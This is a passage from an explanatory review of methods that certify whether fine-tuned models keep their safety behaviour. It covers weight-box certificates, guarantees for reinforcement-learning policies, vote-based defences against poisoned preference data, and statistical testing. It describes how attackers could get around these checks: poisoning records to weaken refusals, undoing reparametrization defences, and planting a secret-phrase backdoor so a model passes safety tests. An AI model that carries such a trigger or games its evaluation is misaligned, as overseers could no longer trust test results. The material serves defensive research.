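The check uses a finite sample, whereas the guarantee concerns average error over a whole distribution. The researchers correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent examples with errors between 0 and 1, they add

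√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

to the measured average, which gives a valid limit with confidence 1 − β. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this adds 3.9 percentage points.

The paper states the correction for a single updated model. Covering the whole box requires applying the correction to the worst-case errors from the interval calculation, on examples that played no part in choosing the box. The paper's text calls for data held out from training, but its printed algorithm uses the same dataset to train the model and compute its region. The method also saves many candidate boxes and chooses among them later, so the confidence calculation should allow for all of them.

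### From small classifiers to language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified all the weights of a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. In a timing test with two consecutive tasks, training with their method took 43 seconds, including 13 to compute the certified region, while ordinary training took 16. The region's location mattered as much as its size. Accuracy on the next task averaged 20% with an ordinary search and 73% when the researchers used examples from that task to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze.

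For larger models, the researchers certified only the classifier on top of a frozen network. In one text experiment, OpenAI's embedding model and four others converted comments into vectors, and a single linear layer labeled the vectors as hate speech or not. They trained that layer on one dataset, computed a region for it and then updated it on five others. This gave useful lower bounds on accuracy on the original task, sometimes with lower accuracy on the new task. The guarantees cover the classifier's accuracy but not changes to a language model's answers.

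For a single linear layer, the range for each score is exact because there are no later layers to widen the bounds. The same approach could cover a language model if fine-tuning changed only the final matrix, which turns activations into scores. Suppose the final activation vector has 4,096 entries of typical size 1. Moving each weight by up to r can change a score by about 3,300r. Two scores can move in opposite directions, so a token that leads by 2 stays ahead for r up to about 0.0003. That is slightly more than each weight moved in the five-step attack on Llama by Qi and colleagues, but their training changed weights throughout the network.

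With more layers, the ranges quickly become too wide because interval arithmetic does not track when two numbers depend on the same earlier value. If h lies between 0.9 and 1.1, h − h is zero, but treating the two copies as independent gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

This loss is severe in wide layers. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random entries, scaled so that a typical vector keeps its length, the absolute values in each row add up to about 51, so a range of ±r in every input becomes about ±51r in every output. Ten such layers multiply the range by about 10¹⁷, while the product of their operator norms, each about 2, is only about 1,000.

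Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider. Changes to early layers pass through more of the network than changes to later ones, so the search may leave the early layers effectively frozen. The method applies in principle to networks of any size, but for a large language model the box might allow almost no training.

### Listing every dangerous situation

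*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same method to reinforcement-learning policies, networks that choose an action in each situation. It assumes an engineer can label every action that could lead directly to danger, such as stepping toward a hole in the ice. For each situation with at least one dangerous action, the method lists the safe actions. It then computes a box of weights within which the policy's top choice is always safe. Later training can use any algorithm that keeps the weights in the box.

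When the list is complete, the guarantee is certain and needs no correction for sampling. It covers the original task when the policy chooses actions greedily, but not dangers that appear only in the new task. In tests on small grid worlds, the certified policies stayed safe on the original task while they learned a new one. Policies trained only with a penalty for changing important weights could forget how to avoid the dangers.

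The certificate lets the policy switch between several safe actions, much as a language model might switch between two ways of refusing. But for open-ended text, listing every possible text is impossible, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² texts of 20 tokens. An engineer would also need a formal rule for which next tokens are dangerous.

### Limiting the number of poisoned records

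If an attacker can alter only part of the training data, a certificate can bound the effect of those alterations instead of the size of the update. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, do this for post-training data, including records of which of two answers someone preferred. They divide the records into separate groups, train one model on each group and let the models vote on every token. Altering one record affects only one model, so it changes at most one vote per token.

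Suppose 70 of 100 models vote for the first token of a refusal and 20 vote for the runner-up. Altering one model can move one vote from the refusal token to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After 24 alterations, the refusal token still leads by 46 to 44. In general, k alterations can't change the result if the lead is at least 2k + 1, a property Ghitu and Wicker call stability.

They also define validity, which guarantees only that an attacker can't produce a chosen harmful output. Suppose 50 models vote for "I" as the first token, 48 for "Sorry" and two for "Sure". Changing one vote could tie the two refusals, so the first token isn't stable. But an attacker who wants "Sure" to win has to change 32 votes, which leaves 34 for "Sure" and 33 for each of the others.

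Later tokens need more care, because changing one token changes the input for the next. Ghitu and Wicker account for this and report guarantees for eight consecutive tokens in models trained on preferences. They certify validity across 20 or more tokens in over 90% of cases against nine altered records. In tests with actual attacks, the voting method reduced the attacks' success rates from 40–48% to below 6%.

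The main drawback is that every answer requires running many models. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes answering faster but weakens the guarantee. The certificate also compares the result with what the same voting system would have produced without the alterations, rather than with the original model. If harmless records weaken refusals, the voting system can lose those refusals too, even though the certificate still holds. The certificate also doesn't help when a customer with harmful intent supplies the entire dataset.

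### Making harmful training slower

Nobody can enforce a box or a projection on weights that anyone can download. Some researchers therefore try to make harmful training require more compute by changing the singular values of the weight matrices without changing the model's outputs.

A toy model has two outputs, ab and cd, and all four weights equal 1. With a squared-error loss, the curvature is about 2 for each output, so gradient descent is stable for step sizes below about 1. If a is changed to 100 and b to 0.01, the outputs stay the same, but the curvature for ab rises to about 10,000 and the largest stable step size falls to 0.0002. Training that has to change cd then needs roughly 5,000 times as many steps.

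This can support a theorem about how quickly a particular training method converges, but it doesn't guarantee that refusals survive. An attacker can also set a and b back to 1 without changing the model's outputs, then train at the usual speed. The guarantee therefore holds only if the attacker doesn't find a better-scaled version of the same model.

### Testing the finished model

A statistical test can bound the failure rate however the weights have changed. Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from a stated distribution, samples one answer to each and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be

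(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−np).

For p = 3/n, that is at most e^(−3), or just under 5%. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the limit is 0.3%, far tighter than the 3.9% from Hoeffding's inequality. The 0.53% limit in the opening section also came from 1,000 tests, but it used a two-sided interval and 99% confidence. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure.

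A test that finds a few failures can still give an upper bound on the failure rate. CSULoRA's attack success rate of 1.73% for Llama corresponds to nine failures on the 520 requests in AdvBench. If those requests were independent draws from some distribution, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 3%. But AdvBench is a fixed list that researchers compiled, so that limit doesn't apply to the requests a deployed model receives.

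A bound can sometimes transfer to another distribution. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test distribution, the failure rate in use is below 30/n. If users send a type of jailbreak that the test distribution leaves out, there is no such limit, so the bound doesn't transfer.

If the judge misses half of all failures at random, finding none guarantees only a failure rate below 6/n. If a company tests 100 adapters and wants 95% confidence that all 100 limits hold at once, it has to replace 3/n with about 7.6/n.

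The test prompts should stay secret until fine-tuning is finished, because otherwise a developer could train the model to refuse just those prompts. Even then, an attacker could train the model to comply with harmful requests only when they contain a secret phrase. If the test distribution never produces that phrase, the model can pass a test of any size.
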